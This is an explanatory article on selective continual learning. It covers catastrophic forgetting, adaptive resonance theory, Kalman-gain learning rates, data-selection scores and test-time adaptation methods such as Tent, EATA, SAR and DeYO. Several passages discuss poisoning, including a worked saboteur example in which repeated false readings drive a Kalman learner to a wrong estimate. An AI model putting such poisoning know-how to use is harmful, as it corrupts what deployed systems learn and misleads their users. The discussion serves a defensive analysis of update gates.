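# Models that learn from some inputs and hold firm on others

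## What does it mean to learn from some inputs and not others?

Continual learning is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to keep learning after its initial training without losing what it already knows. The large AI models in commercial use mostly lack it. Developers train a model, release it, and leave its internal numbers unchanged until they train a replacement. A model that learned from every input would soon overwrite older knowledge and learn lies and mistakes along with facts. Selective learning is a middle course in which the model changes in response to some inputs but not others. Researchers have proposed ways to do this since the 1970s.

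### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output was. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and its usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the piece that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Many researchers also use this quantity to measure surprise, meaning how improbable an input is under the model.

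Learning happens in gradient steps. For every weight, calculus supplies a slope, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The training program then moves each weight a short way downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is a small number that the developers choose. This formula has no term for truth, so a gradient step on a sentence makes that sentence more probable whether it is true or false.

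Fine-tuning means taking further gradient steps on a smaller, more specific set of examples after the main training. It can change all the weights, or leave them fixed and train only a small addition called an adapter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the most common kind of adapter, adds the product of two thin grids of numbers to a large grid of weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's account of the field in Transformer, compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for small changes but can't turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

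A model can also use information without a gradient step. Whatever a user types goes into the context, the text that the model processes at one time, and affects the answer. The weights stay the same, so a new conversation begins without that information. Chat products that seem to remember their users keep notes in a separate database and copy the relevant ones back into the context.

### Plasticity, stability and catastrophic forgetting

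Plasticity is a model's ability to learn from new inputs, and stability is its ability to keep what it has already learned. A network with two weights is enough to show how plasticity and stability conflict. Suppose its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input, and both weights are 1. It has correctly learned to answer 2 for the input (1, 1). Now it must learn to answer 3 for the input (1, 0), where it currently answers 1.

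Gradient steps on the new example raise the first weight from 1 towards 3. They don't change the second weight, because the second input is zero. When the first weight reaches 3, the model gets the new example right, but it now outputs 4 instead of 2 for the old input (1, 1).

The network can answer both examples correctly with weights of 3 and −1, and training that alternated between the two would find those values. The training steps lost the old answer because the new example carries no information about the old one. Researchers call this loss of earlier knowledge through new training catastrophic forgetting. *Intrinsic Rewards from Self-Organizing Feature Maps for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites McCloskey and Cohen's 1989 work for it, and Transformer reports that it remains a problem in modern language models, with some evidence that larger ones may forget more. A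 common measure is retention, the share of previously correct answers that are still correct after an update. In the two-weight network, retention is zero.

### The range between frozen and always learning

Selective learning can be pictured as a learning rate that differs from one input to the next. A frozen model has a rate of zero for every input it receives in use, so it is perfectly stable but has no plasticity. A model that always learns applies the same positive rate to every input. Selective methods lie between the two. Some vary the rate from input to input, and others let only certain weights change. Test-time adaptation, for instance, adjusts a trained model to the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, usually because they differ from its training data. Test-time training takes gradient steps on the current input, such as a long document, while the model is still processing it.

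Both ends of the range have drawbacks. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that a larger training set cannot solve a frozen model's problem with unfamiliar data, because real data always contain unseen cases and keep changing. Somebody has to collect new data and rebuild the model. Transformer describes two dangers for a model that always learns. Malicious users could teach it to be racist through their feedback, and well-meaning users, given enough updates, would probably make it forget its original training. These dangers need different remedies, because a method that perfectly prevented forgetting would still let a model learn a lie and would then preserve it.

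### An early answer: adaptive resonance theory

Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces the theory of that name (ART) to two of his papers from 1976, and the phrase "stability-plasticity dilemma" to a 1980 paper. ART began as an account of how brains learn to recognise new things without erasing what they already recognise. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, described a network based on ART that sorts patterns into categories it creates. The network has to learn about significant new events but stay stable when events are irrelevant or often repeated. It does this with a threshold called vigilance, which lets an input change a stored category only if the two match closely enough.

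*A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019) gives the equations for ART 1, the first engineering version of the theory.

1. The input arrives as a list of features, each present or absent. Every category in memory has a template, which is also a list of features.
2. Each category receives a score, and the highest score wins. The score is L × (features shared with the input) ÷ (L − 1 + features in the template), where L is a constant greater than 1. For the same overlap, a shorter template scores higher.
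3. The network computes the match between the winner and the input: the features they share, divided by the features in the input.
4. If the match is at least as high as the vigilance setting, the network enters a state called resonance, and only then does learning take place. The template drops every feature that the input lacks.
5. If the match is too low, the network suppresses that category for the moment and tries the one with the next highest score.
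6. One unused category always takes part in the competition. Its template starts with every feature present, so any input matches it fully. When the search reaches it, its template becomes a copy of the input and a new category exists.

In this example, the world has eight possible features, a to h. The input has features a, b, c and d, and L is set to 2. The network already has two categories, P and Q.

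| Category | Template | Shared features | Score | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | a, b | 2 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| Q | b, c, d, e, f | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Unused | a to h | 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

P has the highest score, so the network tests it first. With vigilance at 0.7, P fails and Q passes. Q's template shrinks to b, c and d, while P stays as it was. With vigilance at 0.8, both fail, the unused category takes the input, and neither P nor Q changes. Raising vigilance therefore replaces a few broad categories with many narrow ones, and in the extreme case each holds a single example.

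The stability comes from step 4. A template can lose features but never regain them, so a category with five features can change at most five times. This behaviour fits the formal definition of stability given by Brito da Silva and colleagues, which requires that no template return to an earlier value once it has changed and that an endless stream of inputs produce only a finite number of categories. Carpenter and Grossberg reported that their network settles in this way for any binary patterns, in any order.

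Carpenter and Grossberg proposed that vigilance should rise when a wrong recognition leads to a bad result. Match tracking, a later refinement, raises it by the smallest amount that will force a new search. If Q had accepted the input above and the resulting prediction had proved wrong, vigilance would rise to just over 0.75, Q would fail the test, and the search would continue. Grossberg gives the letters E and F as a case that needs such correction, because they look alike and only a reader's culture makes them separate categories.

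ART is still under development. *Deep ARTMAP* (2025) uses the same vigilance check and describes ART algorithms as typically immune to catastrophic forgetting. But somebody must choose the vigilance setting, and Brito da Silva and colleagues observe that this merely replaces the older problem of choosing how many categories to have. They also list dependence on the order of the inputs among the open problems. The match formula has a weakness too. In the example, an input with feature b alone would match P fully at any vigilance setting and would reduce P's template to b. Fuzzy ART, a widely used successor, typically codes the absence of features as well as their presence, partly because eroded templates cause categories to proliferate.

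The more serious limit for trust is that vigilance tests how closely an input resembles what the network has already learned. A plausible lie therefore passes the test, while a true but surprising correction fails it and is stored in a new category alongside the old error.

Stability is not always desirable, either. Grossberg restricts ART to recognition and similar kinds of learning. For the control of movement, he considers catastrophic forgetting good, because the settings that suited an infant's limbs are no use to an adult. Facts also go out of date, so a model that retained every old answer would retain obsolete ones.

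### Three separate decisions

ART can settle several matters with one search because each category has its own template, and changing Q does not affect P. A language model has to settle them separately because it spreads its knowledge across weights that serve many purposes. Suppose a customer tells a company's assistant that one of the company's offices has moved.

An update gate is the rule or component that decides, for each input, whether the model should learn from it and how strongly. The gate can use surprise as a signal, but a new address from a customer will be surprising whether the customer is right, mistaken or lying. Some systems therefore add a verifier, a separate human or machine judge that approves or rejects a claim before the model learns it. A verifier matters most against poisoning, in which someone deliberately places false or harmful material where a model will learn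 from it.

A system can store a change in its main weights, in an adapter, or in fast weights, a small set of parameters that change during use while the rest stay fixed. It can also store the change outside the network, in a file that it looks up. The choice affects how much else the update disturbs and how easily the developers can undo it. Undoing an update by restoring previously saved parameters is called rollback.

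The last decision is when to use what the model has learned. The new address should change the model's answers to "Where is the office?" and "Which station is nearest to it?", but not the address it gives for any other office. The scope of a learned change is the set of inputs on which it should alter the answer. A system can accept a true claim, store it safely, and still get the scope wrong, either by repeating the new fact only when someone uses the original wording or by applying it where it does not belong.

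### How much it matters, and how hard it is

Prominent people in AI disagree about both. Transformer collects several of their statements from 2025. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him some months later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August that there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Transformer's quotation does not include the evidence. Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

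Others doubt that the problem needs a dedicated solution. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that larger systems will become indistinguishable from human learners in this respect without any special algorithm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that models could transform society even if they never acquired the ability. Part of the dispute is over what counts as learning. Someone who counts long contexts and good notes will think the goal is much nearer than someone who requires the weights to change.

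In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues set a higher standard than any of them by comparing models to a child who learns a whole language. They write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" and that recent work on adapting models during use amounts to minor variations on a rigid system. By that standard, they think fully autonomous learning of broad scope is probably decades away. This does not directly contradict Douglas, since a product could learn usefully from its work and still learn far less than a child.

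They propose giving a separate controller the choice of what to learn. System A learns by observation, as a language model does from text. System B learns by acting and seeing what happens. The controller, System M (for "meta-control"), handles none of the raw data. It monitors a few summary signals, including prediction error, uncertainty and novelty, and for a robot also bodily states such as energy level. In response, it opens or closes the paths along which data flow between the other two systems and a memory of past episodes. It can turn learning on or off in either system, supply a target or an internal reward, or replay old experiences for further training. They point out that in machine learning today, human engineers do this work when they select data and design the training recipe.

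System M would not learn during the machine's life. Dupoux and colleagues want its rules fixed in advance, as evolution fixes an animal's, and they would find those rules by simulation. An inner loop runs a whole learning lifetime under one set of rules, and an outer loop adjusts the rules according to how well that lifetime went. This would take an enormous amount of computation, because each lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point and the search may need millions. Dupoux and colleagues offer no experiment and call the design a blueprint, but they cite existing methods that do parts of the job, such as active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples it trains on next.

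The paper also connects the choice of inputs with trust. Children learn more from teachers they judge reliable, and System M would likewise weight each lesson by trust in its source. Dupoux and colleagues think present systems cannot do this because the people who curate the training data make all such judgements beforehand. But they leave a full specification of the controller's signals outside the paper's scope, so how a machine would work out whom to trust remains open. They also warn that a system with more freedom to explore is harder to keep to its intended objectives, and suggest that people may need to be able to audit System M and intervene in it.

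## How much should one input change a model?

If the learning rate differs from one input to the next, a rule has to set it. Statisticians have worked out the best possible rule for a learner that estimates a single number. The rule uses two quantities that nobody can measure for a large language model, but it shows what a good update gate would have to depend on.

### The best step for a single number

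Suppose a learner estimates the temperature of a room at 20 degrees, and a thermometer then reads 30. Either could be wrong. Let P be the variance of the estimate, meaning the average squared size of its error, and let R be the variance of the noise in the reading. Both errors average zero, and neither depends on the other. The learner moves its estimate a fraction K of the way towards the reading:

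new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate)

The new error is (1 − K) times the estimate's old error plus K times the reading's error, so its variance is

(1 − K)² × P + K² × R

A small K leaves most of the old error in place, while a large K lets in most of the noise. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when (1 − K) × P = K × R. Solving for K gives

K = P / (P + R)

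Engineers call this fraction the Kalman gain, after Rudolf Kálmán, who published the general method in 1960. It is a learning rate between 0 and 1. After the step, the variance of the estimate falls to (1 − K) × P, because the learner now has more evidence.

If P is 4 and the thermometer is good (R is 1), the gain is 0.8 and the new estimate is 28. If the thermometer is poor (R is 36), the gain is 0.1 and the new estimate is 21. Now suppose somebody may have turned on a heater since the last reading. The estimate is still 20 but is much less certain, so P rises to 36. The gain is then 0.5 even with the poor thermometer, and the estimate moves to 25.

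| Situation | P | R | Gain | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good thermometer, steady room | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 28 |
| Poor thermometer, steady room | 4 | 36 | 0.1 | 21 |
| Poor thermometer, room may have changed | 36 | 36 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Fairly good thermometer, room may have changed | 36 | 4 | 0.9 | 29 |

The size of the gap that the learner should expect depends on P + R, which is 40 both for the poor thermometer in the steady room and for the fairly good thermometer in the room that may have changed. A reading of 30 is therefore equally surprising in both cases, yet the right step is 1 degree in the steady room and 9 degrees in the other. The learner can't tell from the surprise alone whether to learn less because of noise or more because of change.

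The gain also changes over time. If the room's temperature stays constant, the poor thermometer's gain falls from 1/10 to 1/11 to 1/12 over successive readings, so the learner gradually stops updating, as it should. If the temperature drifts, P grows again between readings and the gain settles above zero. Drift that adds 0.4 to P each time holds the gain at 0.1, and drift that adds 18 holds it at 0.5. So any constant learning rate is ideal for only one ratio of drift to noise.

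### People learn faster when the world is changing

*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people adjust their learning rates to volatility, which is how quickly the thing they are estimating changes. Eighteen people chose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle, one of which was correct each time. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the favoured colour was correct 80% of the time, but which colour was favoured switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the volatile phase first. The researchers then used the same kind of update as above to find the learning rate, K, that best explained each person's choices in each phase.

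Participants' learning rates were higher in the volatile phase (t(17) = 2.91, p < 0.005). The researchers compared the participants with a program that applied Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence. The program had to estimate the task's volatility from the outcomes, and its learning rates fell within one standard error of the participants' averages.

A single odd result could equally reflect change or bad luck, but a long run of odd results in the same direction points to change. The program's estimates show how a learner can begin to tell the two apart. After 120 stable trials, the program was confident that blue won 75% of the time and that this would continue. The researchers then cut blue's chances to 20%. Fifteen trials later, the program still gave weight to the possibility that nothing had changed. After 25 more, it had settled on the new rate and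 would have reacted faster to another switch.

Behrens and colleagues report in their supplement that the program predicted 87% of people's choices without a fitted learning rate. Models with fitted learning rates predicted 85% or 86%, so the results favor the Bayesian account, but only slightly. The experiment also tested only one half of the formula, since noise was nearly the same in both phases. *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards* (2017) later found that people can set separate learning rates for wins and losses and raise the rate for whichever outcome is more volatile.

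### Why surprise does not measure what a model can learn

Neural networks have the same difficulty when a surprising input could have more than one explanation. A photograph of a jacket may have a high loss because the model has not yet learned to recognise that kind of jacket, or because somebody labelled it a dress. Training on the mislabelled photograph wastes a step at best.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, proposed a score that separates these cases. They set aside some data, train a second model on it, and compare the two models' losses on each candidate example:

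reducible holdout loss = loss of the current model − loss of the model trained on held-out data

If the second model also fails on an example, similar data do not help predict it, and the example is probably noise. The table applies the formula to three invented photographs.

| Photograph | Current model: probability of label | Loss | Held-out model: probability of label | Loss | Reducible loss |
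|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| Learnable | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.77 |
| Already learned | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.01 |

The learnable photograph has four times the reducible loss of the mislabelled one, but selecting the most surprising photograph would mean training on the mislabelled one.

The formula comes from a symmetry in Bayes' rule. The researchers want to know how much predictions of the held-out data would improve after training on an example. For an ideal Bayesian learner, this equals how much the prediction of the example would improve after training on the held-out data. The second quantity takes far less computation because one extra model can be used for every candidate. Real networks only approximate this equality. When Mindermann and colleagues replaced the near-ideal calculation with ordinary training and a small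 second model that never updates, the new ranking of examples had a correlation of only 0.51 with the original.

The approximation still worked well. The researchers gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and trained at each step on the top-scoring tenth of a large random batch. Final accuracy was 91% when they chose images by reducible loss and 85% when they chose at random. It was 28% when they chose the images with the highest loss, because that rule kept picking mislabeled images. On Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing pictures from the web, the method needed 18 times fewer steps on average to match random choice, and it reached a final accuracy of 72%, against 70% for random choice. The second model reached only 62% by itself.

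These results come from ordinary training, where a developer can set aside data of the same kind. The score works poorly for new facts. If a customer tells an assistant that an office has moved, and the held-out data predate the move, both models will assign the new address a low probability. The reducible loss will be close to zero, as it would be for a typing error. Also, if a false claim appears often in the held-out data, the second model will predict it well, so the claim will be scored as worth learning.

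### How far to consolidate a memory

A theory of how the brain learns from noisy experience leads to a similar conclusion. The hippocampus records experiences quickly, and the neocortex learns from them slowly in a process called consolidation. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) propose that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as this improves generalisation, or accuracy on new cases. In older theories, memories eventually transfer in full.

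One model has three small networks. The teacher network represents the environment and produces examples from a fixed rule plus noise. The notebook network, representing the hippocampus, stores each example after one exposure and replays it later. The student network, representing the neocortex, learns from the replays by gradient descent, so the amount of replay determines how much each experience changes the student.

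With a noiseless teacher, more replay always improved the student's predictions. When the signal was four times as strong as the noise, replay improved predictions at first and then made them worse, because the student began to fit the noise in its examples. When the noise was 20 times as strong as the signal, any replay could make predictions worse. It was best to stop replay when predictions stopped improving and leave the remaining detail in the notebook, which could still recall every example. A supervising process could find that point by keeping a tenth of the memories out of training and stopping replay when errors on them begin to rise.

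Sun and colleagues use the example of a girl at a lake with her father. Her neocortex should absorb the regularity that birds there catch fish. She may also remember that her father's shirt matched the strawberries, but she should not generalise from this coincidence. Their test for what to consolidate is predictability, so an arbitrary fact such as the name of France's capital qualifies for full consolidation because it is the same every time.

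The theory could explain why damage to the hippocampus sometimes erases mainly recent memories and sometimes erases old and recent ones alike. Old memories would survive if they were predictable enough to have consolidated. Sun and colleagues call this match with past experiments inconclusive, because nobody yet knows how to measure the predictability of the experiences involved. They also predict that frequent misinformation should consolidate less than rare remarks from a wise source, but they add that this prediction would fail if the brain used frequency as a shortcut for predictability. The prediction also assumes that misinformation is inconsistent, because a teacher that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly predictable in their model.

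### Estimating P for a large network

When a learner has many numbers to estimate, P becomes a table with an entry for every pair of them, because their errors may be correlated. The rank-8 adapter described earlier has about 65,000 trainable numbers, so its table would have about 4.3 billion entries. A model with a billion weights would need a billion billion entries. Mindermann and colleagues call exact Bayesian learning in neural networks intractable for this kind of reason.

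The usual remedy is to keep one variance for each weight and ignore the pairs. *LoKO* (2024) does this for a Kalman filter that trains LoRA adapters. Its experiments on feed-forward networks offer some support for the shortcut, since the full table came to resemble the simplified one as training went on. *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation* (2025) derives a similar rule from theory, in which each weight's effective learning rate is proportional to its variance. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025) surveys methods that store a probability distribution over the weights and keep updating it. These methods are closely related to the penalties on changing important weights that a later section describes.

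Tests that apply these ideas to trained weights are still small. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses uncertainty to set the step size for weights with only two possible values. It also limits how certain a weight can become, since a fully certain weight would stop learning. The method kept learning through 1,000 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with its pixels scrambled differently. The paper reports equal accuracy with 32 times fewer labels and updates, but its object-recognition test froze the network that extracts image features. *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) ran a Kalman filter over a few directions of change in an otherwise frozen language model. Uncertainty collapsed after a few demonstration tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and adaptation then stopped by itself. The task was synthetic, and the paper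 describes its experiments as "intentionally minimal".

The larger tests apply the gain to fast weights, the grid of numbers into which some language models compress what they have read. The grid works as a lookup table. Each token supplies a key and a value, and the model corrects the grid so that the key returns something closer to the value. In most such models, the size of the correction depends on the current token alone. *Kalman Delta Networks* (Bui, Huang and Ying, 2026) adds a running estimate of uncertainty. Repeated evidence about a key lowers the variance and protects what the grid stores there, while expected drift raises the variance again. In the more detailed of the paper's two versions, the grid has one variance for each component of the key. *Memory by Design* (2026) instead keeps a full table covering every pair of components, so its computation per token grows with the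 square of the key's length.

Bui and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The more detailed version reached a perplexity of 15.04 on Wikipedia text, against 15.40 for KDA, the established design they built on. Perplexity measures average surprise, so lower is better. Accuracy across six standard tests hardly differed, at 60.45% against 60.28%. The gap was wider when the models had to find one fact among similar ones in a text of about 4,000 tokens. The more detailed version scored 33.8%, compared with 26.6% for KDA and 31.4% for the best of the other models without attention layers. Uncertainty tracking seems to help most where new entries could overwrite old ones. But these updates happen only in a temporary memory, and the trained weights stay fixed while the model reads.

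### Estimating R for a sentence

A manufacturer can measure a thermometer's noise by testing it against a better one, but nobody has a corresponding figure for a sentence. Bui and colleagues have the network compute the noise value, R, from each token, along with a separate value for expected drift. Training adjusts the formulas for both values to improve prediction.

*Voltic* (Hejabi, Dehghani and Piray, 2026) also computes separate values for noise and for change, and its tests vary the two separately. In each test, a small model receives a list of keys and values three times and must then give the current value of each key. In one version, each value has a 30% chance of changing before the second showing and again before the third. In another, the true values stay fixed, but each displayed value has a 25% chance of being wrong. A final version includes both changes and errors. The table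 gives average accuracy over five training runs for both forms of Voltic and two competitors.

| Model | Neither | Change only | Noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltic-D | 100.0% | 99.3% | 88.3% | 69.9% |
| Voltic-Q | 100.0% | 99.5% | 87.6% | 72.9% |
| KDA | 100.0% | 48.8% | 84.1% | 70.9% |
| xLSTM (hybrid) | 99.9% | 87.1% | 85.6% | 65.0% |

Voltic's advantage is clearest when values change. KDA succeeded in some of those runs and failed in others, so its average hides wide variation. With noise alone, Voltic-D comes close to the limit of about 89%, which is what a rule would score if it took the most common of the three displayed values and guessed when all three differed.

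The combined task should be the main test of whether a model can tell change from noise, but it is a weak one because a model could get the best possible score without telling them apart. The last value shown is correct 75% of the time, so a rule that always repeated it would beat every model in the table. No other rule does better at the task's rates of change and error.

Evidence from ordinary text is also limited. Hejabi and colleagues trained language models of only 45 million parameters, and the seven recurrent designs they compared scored within about one percentage point of each other on reasoning tests. Their estimates of noise and change depend only on the input, not on how far it departs from what the memory holds. Training rewards whatever estimates help predict the next token, so a fluent false statement may well get the same R as a fluent true one.

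### Lies are not random noise

Even a correct R would not protect a learner from deliberate deception. The derivation of the gain assumed that errors average zero and are independent of one another, but someone who wants to mislead a model chooses errors that all point the same way.

Suppose the room is at 20 degrees, the learner's estimate is 20 with P at 4, and a saboteur sends false readings of 30 through a channel with R at 36. One false reading moves the estimate to 21, nine move it to 25, and 91 move it to 29.1. By then P has fallen to 0.36, because the formula treats every repetition as new evidence. A correct reading of 20 with the same R would now move the estimate by less than a tenth of a degree.

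Copied mistakes have the same effect without malice, since a hundred web pages that repeat one error are not a hundred independent measurements. Defending against this would require knowing which claims share a source and how reliable that source is, but R describes only the scatter of individual readings. Treating the saboteur's channel as ten times noisier would delay the damage, but 910 false readings would still bring the estimate to the same 29.1 degrees.

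## How do image classifiers choose which inputs to adapt to?

A classifier in use receives images without labels, so it can't compare its predictions with the right answers. Researchers have instead trained the classifier to be more confident, and used its confidence to choose which images it learns from. Most of this work concerns test-time adaptation to images altered by fog, blur, sensor noise or an unfamiliar style.

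### Tent and the entropy of a prediction

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, measured confidence by entropy. If a classifier gives each class c a probability p(c), then

entropy = − sum over all classes of p(c) × ln p(c)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln C, when C classes share it equally. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Wang and colleagues found that low-entropy predictions on corrupted images were more often correct, and that heavier corruption raised entropy and loss. They therefore trained the model during use to lower the entropy of its predictions.

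Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside a network within a steady range. It handles each batch of images in four steps.

1. For each channel (one of the features that a layer computes), the layer subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Tent takes both figures from the current batch instead of the training data.
2. The layer multiplies the result by a scale and adds a shift, which are both trainable numbers.
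3. The network makes its predictions, and Tent averages their entropy over the batch.
4. Tent takes a gradient step on the scales and shifts to lower that average. These numbers make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the new values take effect with the next batch.

The main test was ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity to 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. Tent's error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for step 1 alone (no gradient steps) and 50.2% for a model trained on adversarial noise. Tent also cut a house-number classifier's error on handwritten digits from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass through the images. But it raised a handwritten-digit classifier's error on house numbers from 71.3% to 79.8%. That classifier started out mostly wrong, so it had little to gain from becoming surer of its answers.

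### How one answer can take over

Entropy measures only how confident a prediction is. A model that labels every image a cat with probability 1 has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so minimizing entropy can produce a useless model.

A classifier with two classes shows how training can reach it. Let z be its score for an image, positive for cat and negative for dog, and let p = 1 / (1 + e^−z) be the probability of cat. The slope of the entropy with respect to z is

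−z × p × (1 − p)

A gradient step reduces the loss by raising z when z is positive and lowering it when z is negative. This makes each existing prediction more confident.

Suppose a batch has four images with scores of 1, 1, 1 and −0.5, and training can change only a shift added to all four scores. Each of the three cat predictions pushes the shift up with a strength of 0.197, and the dog prediction pushes it down with a strength of 0.117, so the shift rises. Once it passes 0.5, the dog's score is positive too, and the classifier labels all four images as cats. Every image then pushes the shift up, and the entropy falls towards zero.

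Wang and colleagues recognised that optimising a single prediction has this trivial solution, so they used batches of images with shared parameters to prevent it. This works poorly when one answer dominates a batch or when updates continue for a long time. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested Tent on one kind of corruption after another without resetting it. After the first three kinds, its accuracy fell rapidly on both corrupted and original photographs, eventually to 0%. When they mixed all 15 kinds at the highest severity, Tent scored 2.3%, while the same model scored 18.0% without adaptation.

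### EATA's two filters

Niu and colleagues first adapted a model to only the images it was most or least certain about, then tested it on all the images. Adapting to the images it was most certain about helped more, and adapting to those it was least certain about could reduce accuracy. Their method, EATA, therefore uses two filters to choose which images the model adapts to.

The reliability filter admits an image only if the entropy of its prediction is below 0.4 × ln C, where C is the number of classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so ln C is 6.91 and the threshold is 2.76 nats. EATA then multiplies the loss of each admitted image by e^(threshold − entropy), which gives more weight to more certain predictions. The table applies these formulas to four possible predictions.

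| Prediction | Entropy | Admitted | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.13 | Yes | 14.0 |
| 0.9 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 1.02 | Yes | 5.7 |
| 0.5 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 4.15 | No | 0 |
| 0.5 on each of two classes | 0.69 | Yes | 7.9 |

The filter admits uncertain predictions, such as one split between two breeds of dog. It would even admit a prediction divided equally among 15 classes, which has an entropy of 2.71. It also can't detect confident mistakes. If the 0.99 in the first row is on the wrong class, the image still passes and receives the largest weight in the table.

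The redundancy filter uses cosine similarity to compare a prediction with a running average of the predictions EATA has recently adapted to. The similarity is 1 if the two lists of probabilities are identical and 0 if they have no class in common. On ImageNet, EATA skips an image if the similarity is 0.05 or more. If the running average is spread evenly over 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 0.032, so the filter lets the image through. If the predicted class already has twice its even share of the average, the similarity is about 0.063 and EATA skips the image. The filter therefore saves computation and also works against the takeover by one class described above.

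Most of the gain in accuracy came from the reliability filter and its weights. They reduced Tent's error from 71.6% to 65.7% on photographs with the heaviest Gaussian noise. Adding the redundancy filter brought the error to 65.0% and cut the number of images needing a gradient calculation from 26,694 to 19,121, out of 50,000. EATA scored 26.6% on the mixture of 15 corruptions that had reduced Tent to 2.3% accuracy. With one image per batch, a version with only the filters scored 0.1%, the same as Tent and below the unadapted model's 2.2%. A single image also gives poor normalisation statistics, and pooling it with the previous 63 raised the score to 32.4%.

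A method that adapts to foggy images should still work on clear ones. Niu and colleagues tested this by adapting each model to corrupted photographs and then measuring its accuracy on the originals. EATA's accuracy stayed very close to its starting value, even when they never reset the model. This was mainly due to a penalty on changes to important weights rather than to the filters. EATA borrows this penalty from other work, which a later section explains. Adding it made accuracy on the originals much higher and left accuracy on noisy images about the same.

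### SAR and the signs of collapse

SAR, which several of the same researchers published in 2023, keeps EATA's entropy filter but changes the update. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains that SAR steers the model towards a flat area of the entropy surface, where small changes to the parameters have little effect on the entropy. A noisy batch should therefore do less damage. For each batch, SAR looks for the small parameter change that would raise the entropy most, computes the slope at that point, and applies the resulting step to the original parameters.

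*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) describes SAR's other safeguard, a recovery mechanism that undoes the adaptation when the loss on a batch falls close to zero. A loss that low suggests that the model is giving the same confident answer to every input, although in most training it would be a good sign.

Another remedy changes the objective. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists SHOT, which lowers the entropy of each prediction while raising the entropy of the batch's average prediction. This penalizes classifying every image in a batch as a cat, which would be wrong if the batch contained only cats. The survey notes that such safeguards need additional calibration.

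### DeYO's test for shape

An entropy filter lets confident mistakes through, and on some data such mistakes are common. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, studied Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the background can mislead a classifier about whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In the group that the classifier handled worst, the quarter of pictures with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. Maps of the image areas behind each prediction showed that the classifier relied mainly on the bird when it was right and relatively more on the background when it was wrong.

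Their method is DeYO, short for "Destroy Your Object". It cuts the image into a 4 × 4 grid, shuffles the pieces, and runs the classifier again. Shuffling breaks up the object's shape but preserves colours and local texture. DeYO then computes

difference = probability of the predicted class before shuffling − its probability afterwards

Suppose the classifier labels a picture "waterbird" with probability 0.95. If shuffling cuts this to 0.40, the difference is 0.55 and the prediction probably depended on the bird's shape. If the probability falls only to 0.90, the prediction probably depended on something that survived the shuffling, such as the colour of the water. DeYO adapts to an image only if its entropy is low and the difference exceeds a threshold, which worked best between 0.2 and 0.3. It also gives more weight to images with lower entropy and larger differences.

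Lee and colleagues compared the four methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity and on Waterbirds. The middle three rows of the table show results for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The other rows show results for ResNet-50, an older design. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | No adaptation | Tent | EATA | SAR | DeYO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
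| One corruption at a time | 18.0 | 43.1 | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.6 |
| All 15 corruptions mixed | 29.9 | 24.1 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| Classes in unbalanced order | 29.9 | 47.7 | 49.2 | 54.8 | 62.3 |
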